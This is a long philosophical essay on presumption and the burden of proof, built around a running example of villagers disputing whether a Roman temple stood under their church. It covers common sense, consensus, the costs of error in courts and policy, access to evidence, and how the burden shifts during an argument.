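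Walker is less fair when he says that Whately expected to produce faith in sceptics by answering their objections alone. Whately calls it "highly expedient" to offer positive evidence for Christianity, and he warns that having the presumption can harm people. Someone who grows up among Christians may never have asked why he should believe. The first arguments he notices are objections, because they are new to him, and he imagines that he must answer them all or give up his religion. Whately quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that there are objections to a plenum (a space completely full of matter) and objections to a vacuum, yet one of them must be true. Whately thought that converts in Polynesia, who had started by asking why they should accept Christianity, held it on more rational grounds than many people at home.

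### Common sense and received opinion

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid had already defended a narrower presumption in the eighteenth century. It covered principles that human nature leads everybody to believe and that everybody has to take for granted in daily life, such as that the things we see really exist. Reid thought that these principles need no proof, and he observed, in a passage that Dare and Kingsbury quote, that people consider anyone who denies them a lunatic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that "the consent of ages and nations" should have great authority about first principles, "where every man is a competent judge".

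Reid's qualification about competent judges excludes most accepted views. Everybody is in a good position to judge whether there are physical objects, but the villagers are not in a good position to judge what lies three metres under the church, so their agreement about it has no special authority. On this reading, Reid still requires evidence for beliefs. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that for both Reid and Whately, common sense arguably supplies it.

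The twentieth-century American philosopher Roderick Chisholm put the burden of proof on anyone whose theory contradicts common sense. He was concerned with where inquiry can begin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* presents his problem as two questions: what do we know, and how can we tell whether we know something? "Particularists" like Chisholm start with things they think they know and work out the criteria of knowledge from those. "Methodists" start with the criteria. Sceptics say that we cannot answer either question without first answering the other, so we know nothing. Chisholm held that nobody can choose between these positions without begging the question.

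This defence of common sense is candid, but it leaves the sceptic free to start somewhere else. Under one of the rules that Chisholm went on to propose, if a person believes that he remembers perceiving something, and has no ground for doubting it, then it is beyond reasonable doubt for him that he does remember it. Rules like this also seem too generous to people so obstinate that they never notice a ground for doubt.

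Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, gives a better account of when people may rely on what they already believe. He accepts that common sense changes, since people once took for granted false beliefs about the shape of the Earth and the relative intelligence of different races. But he thinks it also has a core that does not change, which includes the belief that many people have lived on the Earth's surface. Some metaphysicians hold that there are no tables or chairs. Kelly is sympathetic to the reply that their theories are false because there obviously are wooden tables.

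Critics call that reply dogmatic. Kelly answers that reasonable people take all their evidence into account. A detective should not ignore something relevant just because he learned it before his investigation began. Likewise, if we know that there are tables, we should use that knowledge in metaphysics. This argument doesn't protect prejudices, since they are not knowledge. Kelly concedes that a prejudice can feel exactly like knowledge to the person who has it, but he doesn't think this happens often enough to justify setting aside everything we believed beforehand.

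On Kelly's account, then, we can rely on a belief in an argument because somebody knows it to be true, not because many people accept it. Ruth can't use this to protect her claim, because Colin is asking whether anybody in the village *knows* that there was a temple.

Kelly also explains how common sense can be overturned. Einstein's special theory of relativity contradicts ordinary beliefs about the physical world, yet physicists accept it. A scientific theory that starts with a very low probability can still meet the heavy burden of proof against common sense if it predicts something surprising and the prediction comes true. A philosophical theory usually has no such opportunity. Kelly notes that waking up tomorrow without enough places to sit would not confirm the theory that there are no chairs.

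Argumentation theorists tend to describe how people treat accepted views without trying to justify that treatment. Plantin, in *Burden of Proof*, compares the burden to inertia in physics, because people carry on as before unless they have a good reason to change. He thinks the best definition of a received opinion is a belief that bears no burden of proof in a given group. Even Descartes, who wanted to doubt all his beliefs, had to support his doubt by imagining an evil genius who deceived him. Plantin adds that the burden reverses where fashion matters. "It's new" becomes a reason to buy something, and people need good reasons for *not* adopting the latest theory. Doury (1998), in *Burden of Proof: A Negociable Argumentative 'Chore'*, likewise says that whoever challenges received opinion, such as someone who claims that 2 + 2 = 5, generally has to do the arguing.

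These descriptions seem accurate, but they do not show that people are right to behave this way. If a received opinion is by definition one that nobody has to defend, then the fact that it is received can't explain why nobody has to defend it. The example of 2 + 2 = 4 is also unhelpful, because people have excellent reasons to believe it apart from its wide acceptance.

### Why acceptance might matter

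Three main reasons might require a critic of an accepted view to argue first. The view's acceptance may be evidence that it is true, reopening the question may waste effort, or people may benefit from keeping things as they are. How good these reasons are depends heavily on how people came to accept the view.

Suppose that ten villagers independently investigated whether there was a temple, and that each was twice as likely to conclude that there was one if there was as if there wasn't. If all ten conclude that there was, their agreement multiplies the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. But if only one investigated and the other nine believe him out of habit, the agreement of all ten multiplies the odds only by two. According to Hansen, Whately thought that deference often depends on feelings, so that one person may defer to another who speaks vigorously, has a soothing manner, or never defers to him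 in return.

Agreement can be even weaker evidence when the people who agree were selected for their belief. If the ten villagers are the committee of a Temple Society, which people join because they already believe in the temple, they would agree whether or not there had been one. Their agreement would be better evidence if they had joined with ordinary doubts and changed their minds after reading the parish records. Pressure has a similar effect. If the vicar dismisses any bell-ringer who questions the temple, the bell-ringers' agreement reflects his policy and is little evidence that the temple existed.

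Agreement that comes from habit can still be evidence, because people sometimes test the beliefs they pick up from one another. Most of the villagers learned from a neighbour that the last bus leaves at six, but if it left at five, many of them would have missed it by now. A false belief that there was once a temple would not have been exposed in this way. ICAR, a French research laboratory, quotes the scholar Jacques Brunschwig's remark that Aristotle trusted common opinion, as long as it was open to scrutiny, because human beings have a natural vocation for truth. This trust seems more reasonable for beliefs that people test in daily life, such as bus times, than for beliefs about ancient history.

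The argument about wasted effort applies to questions that somebody has already examined. In an example from Aijaz and colleagues, a traveller who is late for an appointment comes to a fork in the road and finds good evidence that he should go left. Evidence for going right would still have to meet the same standard, but anyone who now proposes going right should explain why the traveller ought to reconsider the evidence he has. Aijaz and colleagues doubt that a very slight advantage for one road would be enough to require such an explanation.

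If the villagers believe in the temple only out of habit, or were afraid to ask about it, nobody has done the work, so Colin isn't asking anyone to repeat it. In the Temple Society somebody may have done a lot of work, but members who already believed in the temple are unlikely to have searched hard for objections, and an outsider may well have thought of a new one. Even where people have examined a question properly, this argument supports only a modest burden. The critic must say what is new or what they overlooked, but he doesn't have to prove his case before people listen.

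Stability can be valuable even when the accepted view is false or there is nothing for it to be true about. It hardly matters why people in a country drive on the left, and habit is a good reason to continue. If everyone who disliked a village's customs has moved away, the customs presumably suit the people who remain, though this does little for those who left. Stability is harder to justify when it comes from pressure. Plantin quotes John Stuart Mill on the ancient Locrians, who made anyone proposing a new law stand with a halter round his neck. The assembly tightened it immediately if his reasons did not persuade them. This must have made the laws very stable, but that stability did little for the people who would have gained most from changing them.

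Stability also gives people a reason to continue a practice, which is different from a reason to believe a claim. The village can keep the name Temple Lane, but nobody can tell from this whether there was a temple.

### Consensus as a summary of evidence

Dare and Kingsbury deny that acceptance shifts the burden at all in inquiries that aim only at truth. They agree that proposing a new scientific theory usually takes more work than defending an established one, but this is because scientists have already done much of the work for the established theory. Someone who says that smoking causes lung cancer can point to decades of studies, and someone who denies it has to find evidence of the same quality. Both have the same burden, but the first has much less left to do. A consensus is a convenient summary of the evidence, but Dare and Kingsbury think it is not itself evidence that the theory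 is true. They warn against treating an accepted theory as a default that only overwhelming evidence can dislodge, which they think happened when gastroenterologists dismissed early work on the bacterium that causes ulcers.

Some accepted views deserve more respect than others because they summarise evidence that someone can produce. If someone questions the link between smoking and cancer, for example, a specialist can point to the studies. A belief shared by everyone in a village deserves less respect if nobody can say how they know it, because it doesn't summarise any evidence.

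However, Dare and Kingsbury go too far in saying that a consensus is not itself evidence. If a consensus reliably summarises evidence, it is evidence for people who have only the summary. A patient who can't assess the studies on smoking learns a lot from hearing that doctors agree, because he learns that there is probably good evidence and that people who understand it find it convincing. A doctor who has read the studies would be counting them twice if she treated the agreement as a further reason, since the other doctors are mostly relying on the same studies.

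Aijaz and colleagues discuss cases that are harder to explain by work already done. Suppose a stranger introduces himself as Chris. No community has gathered evidence or reached a consensus about his name, yet, as at Rescorla's cocktail party, it would usually be pointless to ask him for proof. Aijaz and colleagues say that claims like this come with "a sort of guarantee", because it is more reasonable to assume that he has evidence than to doubt it. Anyone who wants more should explain why. A detective checking a witness's story can have such a reason, and if the witness answers poorly, the burden may shift.

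They contrast this with someone who announces that he has achieved cold fusion, a nuclear reaction at around room temperature that most physicists think nobody has produced. He has to argue for his claim. People would waste their time if they investigated every such announcement without hearing why it deserved attention, and the claim's conflict with accepted physics counts against it. He also has to argue for the claim if he merely assumes it in a question. If he asks whether his successful cold fusion experiment will get publicity, his listener may first ask for evidence that it was successful.

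Aijaz and colleagues suggest that someone who makes an outrageous claim could put both sides on an equal footing without proving it, perhaps by explaining that the information came from an expert or a government leak. They also make an exception for rumours. People are quick to believe sensational stories, so it may be best to rebut a rumour immediately, even though the person spreading it has given no evidence.

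Dare and Kingsbury can explain the cold fusion case fairly well, since the critic can point to a large body of physics and the inventor has to match it. The stranger's name is harder for them to explain. They could say that he has plenty of evidence and that everyone knows people are rarely wrong about their own names. Both points are true and explain why he has to do little to support his claim, but they don't explain why someone who, without any reason, asks him to support it seems to be in the wrong.

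Aijaz and colleagues think that Dare and Kingsbury almost certainly mean the attitudinal burden. If so, both can be right, because the inventor and the physicist would need equally good grounds for their opinions even though the inventor should speak first. However, Dare and Kingsbury define the burden as a requirement "to argue for or provide evidence for" a position, which sounds more like a rule about speaking. Under such a rule, equal burdens would leave the astronomer who relies on the shape of the Earth open to every unsupported challenge.

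It is less clear what to do when a trustworthy person makes an outrageous claim. If a careful physicist with a good record announces that she has achieved cold fusion, her reputation supports the claim, but its content counts against it. Her record probably isn't enough to make the claim likely, but it is a good reason to look at her experiment. The fact that she bears the burden of proof doesn't excuse a colleague from examining the evidence she offers.

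### Communities with opposite defaults

Even if acceptance does shift the burden, different groups often accept different views. Plantin points out that in a debate about legalising drugs, a supporter of legalisation normally has to speak first. In a group that assumes nobody should prohibit drug use, the supporter of prohibition has to justify himself. Television debates about astrology, which Doury studied, raise a similar difficulty, since many viewers may accept things that astronomers reject.

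Foust's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent?* (2025) applies Whately's ideas to the US Senate's 2018 hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. Foust treats presumption and the burden of proof as pivotal to understanding the hearings, which included an accusation of sexual assault that Kavanaugh denied. People who saw the hearings as a trial would presume him innocent, while those who saw them as a job interview could expect him to show that he was fit for the post. Invoking the burden of proof would not have settled which comparison was right.

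Whately discussed a dispute between a member of the Church of England and a Presbyterian, whose Church has no bishops. He said that each has the presumption in favour of his own Church, because neither should leave it without a sufficient reason. This is sensible advice for someone wondering whether to leave, but it doesn't help the two of them decide whether a Church ought to have bishops, because each can wait for the other to prove his case.

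Whose acceptance counts depends on why acceptance matters in the particular case. If it matters as evidence, the relevant community is the one most likely to have noticed a mistake. Five archaeologists who have studied Roman sites in the area may outweigh four hundred villagers who learned about the temple at school. If the aim is to save effort, the presumption should depend on what the people working on the question have already examined. If the aim is stability, the people who have to live with a change matter most. So Colin may have to make his case to the parish council if he wants it to rename Temple Lane, and Ruth has to convince the archaeologists if she wants them to dig.

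People who expect to disagree can also agree in advance on a source to trust by default. One household accepts that Wikipedia is sometimes wrong, but puts the burden of proof on whoever disagrees with it. A member of the household gave the example of a conversation about Argentine culture that turns to whether poverty has risen or fallen under President Javier Milei. A quick search would turn up claims in both directions. The family can instead accept what Wikipedia says and go back to talking about Argentina. Anyone confident that the article is wrong can pause the conversation and look for better sources.

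Someone who heard about this rule found it odd that a household would need it often. He said that reasonable people usually agree quite easily about what counts as convincing evidence, so needing a rule to resolve factual disagreements may be a warning sign. His own policy is to disengage when people are stubborn and overconfident. The member of the household replied that the rule is for points that come up in passing, when two people searching in good faith can each find an essay that supports them. Nobody needs it for the population of Estonia, because every search gives the same answer, and a point at the centre of a disagreement deserves proper research.

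The reply seems right, and the rule avoids several of the problems with Whately's scheme. The members of the household all agreed to it before they knew whom it would favour, so nobody can pick a convenient presumption halfway through an argument. Anyone who disagrees knows exactly what to do. The rule only requires people to stop arguing for now, whether or not they believe Wikipedia is right. But a guest who had not agreed to the rule would not have that reason to accept what is in the article. The rule would also be a poor way to settle the question of the temple if the article on the village cited only a pamphlet by Ruth's uncle.

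## Costs of error and access to evidence

A household that relies on Wikipedia for Argentina's poverty rate loses very little if the article is wrong, but people who rely on a ladder can lose much more if it is unsafe. Dare and Kingsbury describe a homeowner, Tim, who hires a handyman to clear leaves from his upstairs gutters. The handyman's ladder is too short, so Tim offers him a longer one, and the handyman asks whether it is safe. Tim should give him some reason to think it is safe, and nobody has to show that it is dangerous.

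Dare and Kingsbury explain this by the fact that a fall is much worse than a blocked gutter, so much so that they would rather leave a hundred gutters uncleaned than have one gutter-cleaner fall. This is a better explanation than that Tim is the person asserting something. If he had said "I wouldn't trust that ladder", he would also have been asserting something, but the handyman would hardly have demanded proof before deciding not to climb.

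How sure the handyman should be depends on what he could gain and lose. Suppose that, compared with staying on the ground, he gains B by climbing a safe ladder and loses C by climbing an unsafe one.

| | Ladder is safe | Ladder is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| He climbs | gains B | loses C |
| He stays on the ground | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the ladder is safe, climbing has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C. This is greater than zero only if:

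p > C / (B + C)

If a job pays a man £100 and a fall from his ladder would be as bad for him as losing £100,000, he should climb only if he is more than 99.9% sure that the ladder is safe. If the job pays the same but he only has to reach a low windowsill, and a fall would be as bad as losing £300, he needs to be only 75% sure, even though the evidence about the ladder is the same.

A handyman who is 99% sure the ladder is safe should therefore leave the gutters alone, even though he has excellent reason for his belief. Aijaz and colleagues make a similar point about a ladder that must pass an insurer's safety test. Someone might reasonably believe an untested ladder is safe and still have to stay off it.

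They say a case like this involves an "expected utility imbalance", where utility measures how good or bad an outcome is. The late traveller at the fork in the road faces no such imbalance, because a wrong left turn is just as bad for him as a wrong right turn.

The formula determines how sure the handyman has to be, but not whether anyone has to give him evidence. If he already knows that only one ladder in ten thousand of this make fails, he can climb. Tim has to provide evidence only if the handyman's starting probability is too low. Pigliucci and Boudry call a burden of proof "prudential" when it arises because one error would be worse than the other, and they point out that people still have to consider prior probabilities when assigning it.

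When one error is much worse than the other, a very small probability can also be enough to justify acting. Suppose that staying in bed during a real fire is 10,000 times as bad as getting up for a false alarm. A sleeper who hears the alarm should then get up if the chance of a fire is more than 1 in 10,001. Burnt toast may be by far the most likely cause of the alarm, but a person who wants to stay in bed needs to make sure that toast is the cause.

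### Wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals

Criminal courts also treat one kind of mistake as worse than the other. The American judge Richard Posner, whose account *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) examines, held that the law places a heavy burden on the prosecution because convicting the innocent is a more serious error than acquitting the guilty. Let W be how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit him, and let R be how much worse it is to acquit a guilty person than to convict him. If p is the probability of guilt, convicting has an expected cost of (1 − p)W and acquitting has an expected cost of pR. Convicting is the better choice only if:

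p > W / (W + R)

If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91%. Dare and Kingsbury quote a legal saying that it is better for a hundred guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to go to jail. If this means that a false conviction is a hundred times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 100/101, or about 99%.

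The threshold does not determine how many mistakes courts will make, although people often read such sayings as predictions of that number. Suppose that a thousand defendants come to trial and that, on the evidence, each is 95% likely to be guilty. A court with a threshold of 91% convicts them all, including about 50 innocent people. If each were instead 85% likely to be guilty, the same court would acquit them all, including about 850 guilty people.

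In most civil cases the threshold is one half. This follows from the formula, because the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If a court wrongly orders Colin to pay Ruth £10,000, he loses £10,000. If it wrongly refuses to order him to pay, she loses the same amount. W and R are therefore equal, however large the sum is. Dare and Kingsbury suggest that the threshold is one half because the law regards the stakes in civil cases as lower. This is a weaker explanation, since some civil cases are about millions of pounds and some criminal cases are about a stolen bicycle.

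The presumption of innocence also seems to set the probability of guilt from which jurors should start, which the costs of error do not determine. Posner proposed that they start from even odds. Evidence then raises the probability of guilt above 10/11 if it is more than ten times as likely to exist if the accused is guilty as if he is innocent. Another juror may agree completely about how bad a false conviction is but start by thinking of the accused as one of a thousand people who could have done it. To pass 10/11, that juror needs evidence nearly ten thousand times as likely if the accused is guilty.

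A harder problem is that W and R vary from crime to crime, and *On Rational Jurisprudence* notes that the threshold would vary with them. Acquitting a serial killer could lead to several more deaths. If this made a false acquittal as bad as a false conviction, then under the formula jurors should convict a defendant they thought only slightly more likely than not to be guilty. Courts do not officially lower the standard like this, and most people would be alarmed if they did. One could assign murder a higher W because the sentence is so long, but it would be a coincidence if W and R always rose together. Aijaz and colleagues say that the law values protecting people's rights more than punishing wrongdoers. If that means a court may not take away someone's liberty on weak evidence even to prevent greater harm, then the formula explains why the prosecution's burden is heavy but does not fully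 explain the rule.

### Precaution

A precautionary principle applies the reasoning about ladders to public policy. Dare and Kingsbury describe it as placing the burden of proof on views that would put others at risk if someone relied on them. Pigliucci and Boudry give the example of food additives. A chemist who only wants to know whether an additive is harmful has no reason to favour either answer, but officials deciding whether to allow it in bread may reasonably want someone to show that it is safe.

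How much evidence officials should ask for depends on what the additive is for. Suppose a preservative would cause 9,900 cases of serious illness a year if it were harmful, and would prevent 100 cases of equally serious food poisoning if it were safe. By the ladder formula, officials should be 99% sure it is safe before they allow it. If it would prevent 9,900 cases, they need to be only 50% sure, and thousands of people could fall ill while they waited to be 99% sure. A rule that always places the burden on whatever is new takes account of the harm a new product might do, but not the harm it might prevent.

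Officials must also consider how likely the harm is, since almost anything might conceivably cause cancer. Pigliucci and Boudry say that a discussion about mobile phones and cancer must consider how plausible it is that such weak radiation could cause the disease. They warn that applying a precautionary principle without considering prior probabilities can paralyse policy.

Statistical conventions can hide a decision about how bad each kind of error is. Researchers often design a study to have a 5% chance of reporting an effect that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing a real effect of a given size. McBurney and Parsons (2001) argue that default limits like these may suit science but are not necessarily rational for regulating environmental risks. If a factory may be poisoning a river, missing the poison could be far worse than a false alarm, so a regulator might sensibly accept more false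 alarms to miss fewer real hazards.

Sometimes nobody can estimate the probability. Solum, in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from ignorance, where they cannot. His example is a choice between celery, which is worth 2, and ice cream, which is worth 5 if it is just right and 1 if it is too cold. Someone who knows the probabilities should choose the ice cream if there is more than a one in four chance that it is just right. Someone who doesn't know them might assume that the outcomes are equally likely, choose the option with the best worst case (celery), or choose the option with the best best case (ice cream). Solum thinks no general argument shows that any of these strategies is more rational than the others. Following a strict precautionary principle amounts to always choosing the celery. That may be wise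 when the worst case is a catastrophe, but it needs a separate defence, because the formula cannot justify it without a probability.

The dispute over stomach ulcers shows that the same claim can need different amounts of evidence for different decisions. Dare and Kingsbury criticise the early dismissal of the bacterial theory, but they also report a defence of the doctors. By the 1980s, several weeks of treatment with strong acid-reducing drugs healed about 95% of ulcers with few side effects, whereas the proposed antibiotics had some unpleasant ones. Doctors therefore had good reason to want strong evidence before changing a prescription. This didn't justify keeping the researcher Barry Marshall from presenting his results, since listening to a mistaken talk would have taken only a few minutes. His paper was one of only eight that the Australian Gastroenterology Society turned down from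 the sixty-seven submitted for its 1983 meeting.

### When nobody has to act

A threshold marks the point at which somebody should do one thing instead of another. There is no such point if Colin only wants to adjust his confidence that there was a temple, so Hahn and Oaksford conclude that the burden of proof does little to explain what makes such arguments good or bad.

The parish council needs a threshold of proof once it has to decide whether to pay for an excavation. Suppose that digging costs £10,000 and that finding a temple would be worth £50,000 to the village. The council would gain £40,000 if there is a temple and lose £10,000 if there isn't, so it should dig if the probability of a temple is more than 20%. Ruth could therefore meet her burden even if most councillors still think she is wrong. If digging would also do £30,000 of damage to the church floor, the threshold rises to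 80%, and she needs a much stronger case for the same claim.

Hahn and Oaksford's argument seems right about the amount of evidence, but it matters less for who should speak next. The visitor who asks Ruth how she knows when the last bus leaves is entitled to an answer even if no particular degree of confidence would satisfy him. People also act on their beliefs more often than the contrast between arguing and deciding suggests. A journalist who is 70% sure that a councillor took a bribe can discuss it with her editor, but she needs to be much surer before she prints it.

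Dare and Kingsbury reach a related conclusion by asking what an inquiry is for. They accept that one side can bear a heavier burden in a safety case, a trial or a formal debate, because none of these aims mainly at truth. For example, the guidelines of a debating association in Auckland tell adjudicators not to penalise a factual error unless the other team points it out. The debate is meant to compare the speakers' skills, and the rule would be absurd if the audience wanted to learn about the topic. Trials are closer to inquiries, and generations of lawyers have been taught that cross-examination is the best way ever invented to discover the truth. Dare and Kingsbury reply that lawyers have also become famous for discrediting truthful witnesses. After the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire in New York, in which workers died behind locked doors, the lawyer Max Steuer won an acquittal for the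 owners by discrediting a key witness.

If people only want the truth, though, holding one side to a lower standard makes them more likely to accept that side's mistakes. So Dare and Kingsbury think the burden in such inquiries normally falls on everybody equally. This holds even if people are very cautious about what they believe. Suppose someone considers a false belief four times as bad as a true one is good, and considers having no belief neutral. By the ladder formula, she should believe in the temple only if it is more than 80% likely, and believe there was no temple only if it is less than 20% likely. In between, she should withhold judgement. This high standard applies equally to Ruth and Colin. She would need different standards for them only if she thought one mistake was worse than the other.

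People do hold claims they dislike to higher standards without any such reason. The blogger Scott Alexander called this making "isolated demands for rigor". Colin makes one if he accepts the church guidebook's date for the tower but rejects what it says about the temple because it has no footnotes. A demand for unusually strong evidence is not always a sign of bias, since the handyman is right to want better evidence about a tall ladder than about a short one. It is a sign of bias if the person would ask for less evidence for a conclusion he liked, given the same costs and prior probabilities. Colin can answer the complaint by showing that guidebooks are usually wrong about the Romans, even though they are usually right about towers.

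One objection to equal burdens is that leaving out evidence can sometimes bring people closer to the truth. From the 1970s, many orchestras auditioned musicians behind a screen so that the judges could not see whether a player was a man or a woman. Women's share of the players in the top five American orchestras rose from 5% in 1970 to 25% by 1990, and economists attribute roughly a quarter to a half of the increase to the screens. Dare and Kingsbury agree that the screens improved the judges' decisions. But every candidate played behind one, so nobody had to meet a higher standard.

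### The car buyer and the taxpayer

Dare and Kingsbury accept two real exceptions, in which an unequal burden helps people discover the truth. Someone who sells a used car usually knows its faults much better than a buyer does after a short test drive. Yet under the traditional rule, *caveat emptor* ("let the buyer beware"), the buyer has to find the faults. Dare and Kingsbury explain that the seller has a motive to conceal them and the buyer has a motive to look for them.

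In most countries, income taxpayers have to prove how much they earned, and if they fail, the tax authority's estimate stands. According to New Zealand's official guidelines, the facts are mainly within the taxpayer's knowledge and the taxpayer controls the records. This puts the burden on the person with the best access to the evidence, although that person also has a motive to hide it.

The car seller and the taxpayer both have the best access to the evidence and a motive to conceal it, but only the taxpayer bears the burden. The difference is that the state can more easily make taxpayers honest. A tax authority can audit people and penalise false returns, so it is safe to ask them for the facts first. Dare and Kingsbury say that policing countless small sales would be expensive, and that *caveat emptor* lets the state stay out of them. That is a sensible reason for the rule, but if truth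 were all that mattered, it would probably be better to make sellers disclose every fault they knew about and punish them if they lied, while still encouraging buyers to inspect the car.

Aijaz and colleagues explain the exceptions differently. They treat the used car like the ladder. Someone who is not sure that a car is roadworthy should neither buy it nor drive it, because a bad purchase is worse than a missed bargain. In the tax case, they think the taxpayer's burden is to produce evidence. He can show his payslips faster than an official can reconstruct his income, so he should go first, even if the official has no good evidence for any figure. But the correct figure does not need stronger evidence when the taxpayer states it than when the official does.

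Aijaz and colleagues make the same point in their general reply to Dare and Kingsbury, arguing that people who want only the truth can divide the work of presenting evidence unevenly without setting unequal standards. They add that an aim other than truth does not by itself make the standards unequal. The traveller at the fork wants to reach his appointment, not just to learn where it is, but that alone does not make his standards unequal. Some of the possible mistakes must also be worse than others, which seems right.

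Access to the facts is a risky basis for assigning the burden of proof in criminal law, because the accused often knows better than anyone what he did and why. Ho (2025), in *Should We Be Convicting People We Don't Believe to Be Guilty?*, discusses drug trafficking in Singapore, where the offence has three parts: the accused had a controlled drug, knew what it was and intended to traffic in it. A legal presumption can require the court to assume one of these, such as his intention, unless he disproves it. If the court then finds the evidence about his intention evenly balanced, it has to convict him at a probability of guilt far below ten elevenths. Ho objects that the court convicts someone whom nobody would be justified in believing guilty, and that this undermines the rule of law. The accused's superior knowledge is a weak answer, since it would apply to almost every crime that depends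 on intention.

There is a stronger case for placing the burden on people who have destroyed evidence. Solum imagines a mother who leaves all her money to one of her two sons, Tom and Bill. After her death a servant sees Tom read the will and burn it. Without a will the sons would share equally, so Tom would gain from burning it only if it favoured Bill, and a court can infer that it probably did. In another example, a company shreds files under a routine policy a few days before a rival sues it. The shredding does not suggest that the files were damaging, because the company would have shredded them whatever they contained. A court could still find the shredding unreasonable and make the company prove that it had not broken the law. This may produce the wrong verdict in that case, but it gives all companies a reason to keep their files.

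### The courtroom as a model

Cargile notes in *On the Burden of Proof* that the phrase originally referred to something a judge determined in a legal proceeding, but Ruth and Colin have no judge.

Hahn and Oaksford complain of a "hasty transference" of legal ideas to ordinary argument, and blame Whately for starting it. Walton and Fabrizio Macagno defend the legal model in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*. They argue that trials and ordinary arguments both have an opening where the issue is fixed, a middle where people exchange arguments, and an end where somebody judges whether the case succeeded. They admit that many conversations have no clear opening, but answer that we need to assume some issue to call any remark irrelevant, and that we can usually work out the issue from the context.

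That is a fair reply about relevance, but people can know what they are arguing about without agreeing on how much proof is enough or who wins if nobody supplies it. The legal model fits Wigmore's investor and the parish council, who have a decision to make, much better than it fits two people discussing the Romans over dinner.

Even in court, the effect of a burden of proof may be hard to know. The usual theory of civil trials is that a 50% threshold minimizes mistakes and divides them about equally between plaintiffs and defendants. Allen (2025), in *Larry Laudan, the Pursuit of Truth, and the Meaninglessness of Burdens*, objects that this depends on which cases come to trial. If defendants are more afraid of risk than plaintiffs, many defendants who deserve to win will settle out of court. Plaintiffs will then deserve to win more of the cases that reach trial than usual, and a threshold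 of perhaps 40% would produce fewer mistakes. But changing the threshold would also change who settles, so nobody could be sure of the result.

Allen's example works only if jurors misjudge the probabilities. Suppose they hear a hundred cases and think each plaintiff has a 45% chance of being in the right. With a threshold of 50%, they find for all hundred defendants. If so many honest defendants have settled that 60 of the plaintiffs are in the right, the jurors make 60 mistakes, whereas a threshold of 40% would have led to only 40. But accurate jurors would have put the chance at 60%, and the 50% threshold would then also have led to only 40 mistakes. Allen could reasonably answer that jurors can't know who has settled.

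Allen also argues that every ruling on evidence changes how difficult a burden is to meet. A prosecutor has a harder task where the law lets defendants keep more information out of court, and a plaintiff has an easier one before a lenient judge, although the official standard is the same. He concludes that the effect of telling jurors about any standard is unknowable and varies by courtroom, and that burdens of persuasion are largely meaningless on their own.

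This is a good argument against anyone who hopes to produce exactly ten false acquittals for each false conviction by adjusting the instructions, but "meaningless" is too strong. Jurors who take the instructions seriously will presumably convict fewer people if they have to be sure than if they need only think guilt more likely than not, even if nobody can say how many fewer. The burden also determines who wins when jurors cannot decide.

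Allen and the legal scholar Michael Pardo have long argued that jurors compare the two sides' explanations rather than calculate probabilities. They think this account better fits the purposes of standards of proof. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) replies that probabilities are equally comparative when expressed as odds. In this form, the conviction formula requires the odds of guilt to be greater than W to R, so a juror who considers a false conviction ten times as bad should convict only if guilt is more than ten times as probable as innocence. Few jurors could put numbers on this, but they can still ask whether the innocent explanation is too improbable to worry about.

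Philosophers have no judge or deadline, and Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that the consequences of error, among other grounds, cannot assign the burden of proof in philosophy. Consequences seem a poor guide when people disagree about what they are. In Pascal's wager, failing to believe in a God who exists is far worse than believing in one who does not. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero that God exists is enough to favour belief. But Pigliucci and Boudry point out that the threat of damnation comes from a particular Christian theology, and that God might instead forgive sceptics or even congratulate them on their critical thinking.

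In the debate about free will, the harm of punishing people who could not have acted otherwise could be a good reason to punish people less until we know more. It does not make it any less likely that people have free will, even if someone argues that it puts the burden of proof on those who believe in free will.

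## How the burden passes between the parties

Even if two people agree about who bears the burden of proof when an argument starts, they may disagree about who bears it ten minutes later. Suppose Ruth asks the parish council for a plaque on the church wall that reads "Site of a Roman temple". The council will put it up only if she persuades the councillors that there probably was a temple. Colin opposes her, and the meeting goes like this:

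| Latest move | Who owes a reply | Who loses if the meeting ends now |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth says that there was a temple. | nobody | Ruth |
| Colin asks how she knows. | Ruth | Ruth |
| Ruth says that a gravedigger found part of a Roman altar in the churchyard. | Colin | Colin |
| Colin asks how she knows that it is Roman. | Ruth | Colin |
| Ruth points to its inscription to Jupiter. | Colin | Colin |
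| Colin says that medieval builders may have carted it in from a Roman town ten miles away. | Ruth | Ruth |
| Two geologists disagree about where the stone came from, and nobody has anything to add. | nobody | Ruth |

The table assumes that the councillors find the altar convincing until Colin suggests another possible origin for it, and that they are undecided after that. When he asks how Ruth knows it is Roman, he is making a bare challenge. On the egalitarian view she has to answer, while a foundationalist would let her ignore the question if the altar was obviously Roman. But a person can owe a reply without being in danger of losing. Councillors who had seen the inscription would vote for the plaque even if the meeting ended before Ruth replied.

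Ruth's burden of persuading the council by the end of the meeting is a global burden, and the burden of making the next move is a local one. The local burden passed back and forth several times, but the global burden stayed with Ruth, which is why she lost when the geologists disagreed. If the plaque had instead gone up in 1950 and Colin wanted it removed on the grounds that there was never a temple, he would bear the global burden. Given the same altar and the same disagreement between the geologists, the council would then leave the plaque up.

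If Ruth and Colin had the same conversation over dinner, they could still owe each other replies, but neither would have anything to lose when the evidence ran out. People may still feel that someone has lost, and experimenters have tested whether that feeling depends on who spoke first.

### Outweighing and casting doubt

Colin only had to put the councillors back in doubt, not show that there was no temple. The traveller in Aijaz and colleagues' example needs more than doubt to change his mind. When he reaches the fork, he has no evidence about either route, so neither is the default. Once he finds good evidence for going left, there is what Aijaz and colleagues call "a kind of deliberative inertia". Someone who wants him to go right must then produce evidence that outweighs what he has, because evidence that merely balanced it would give him no reason to prefer the right-hand road.

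Suppose a shopkeeper's directions make a traveller's appointment four times as likely to be on the left as on the right. A passer-by then offers evidence that is three times as likely if the appointment is on the right. The odds are now 4 to 3 in favour of the left, so the traveller should still go left. To justify going right, the new evidence would have to be more than four times as likely if the appointment is there. If the shopkeeper had pointed right instead, someone recommending the left would need equally strong evidence.

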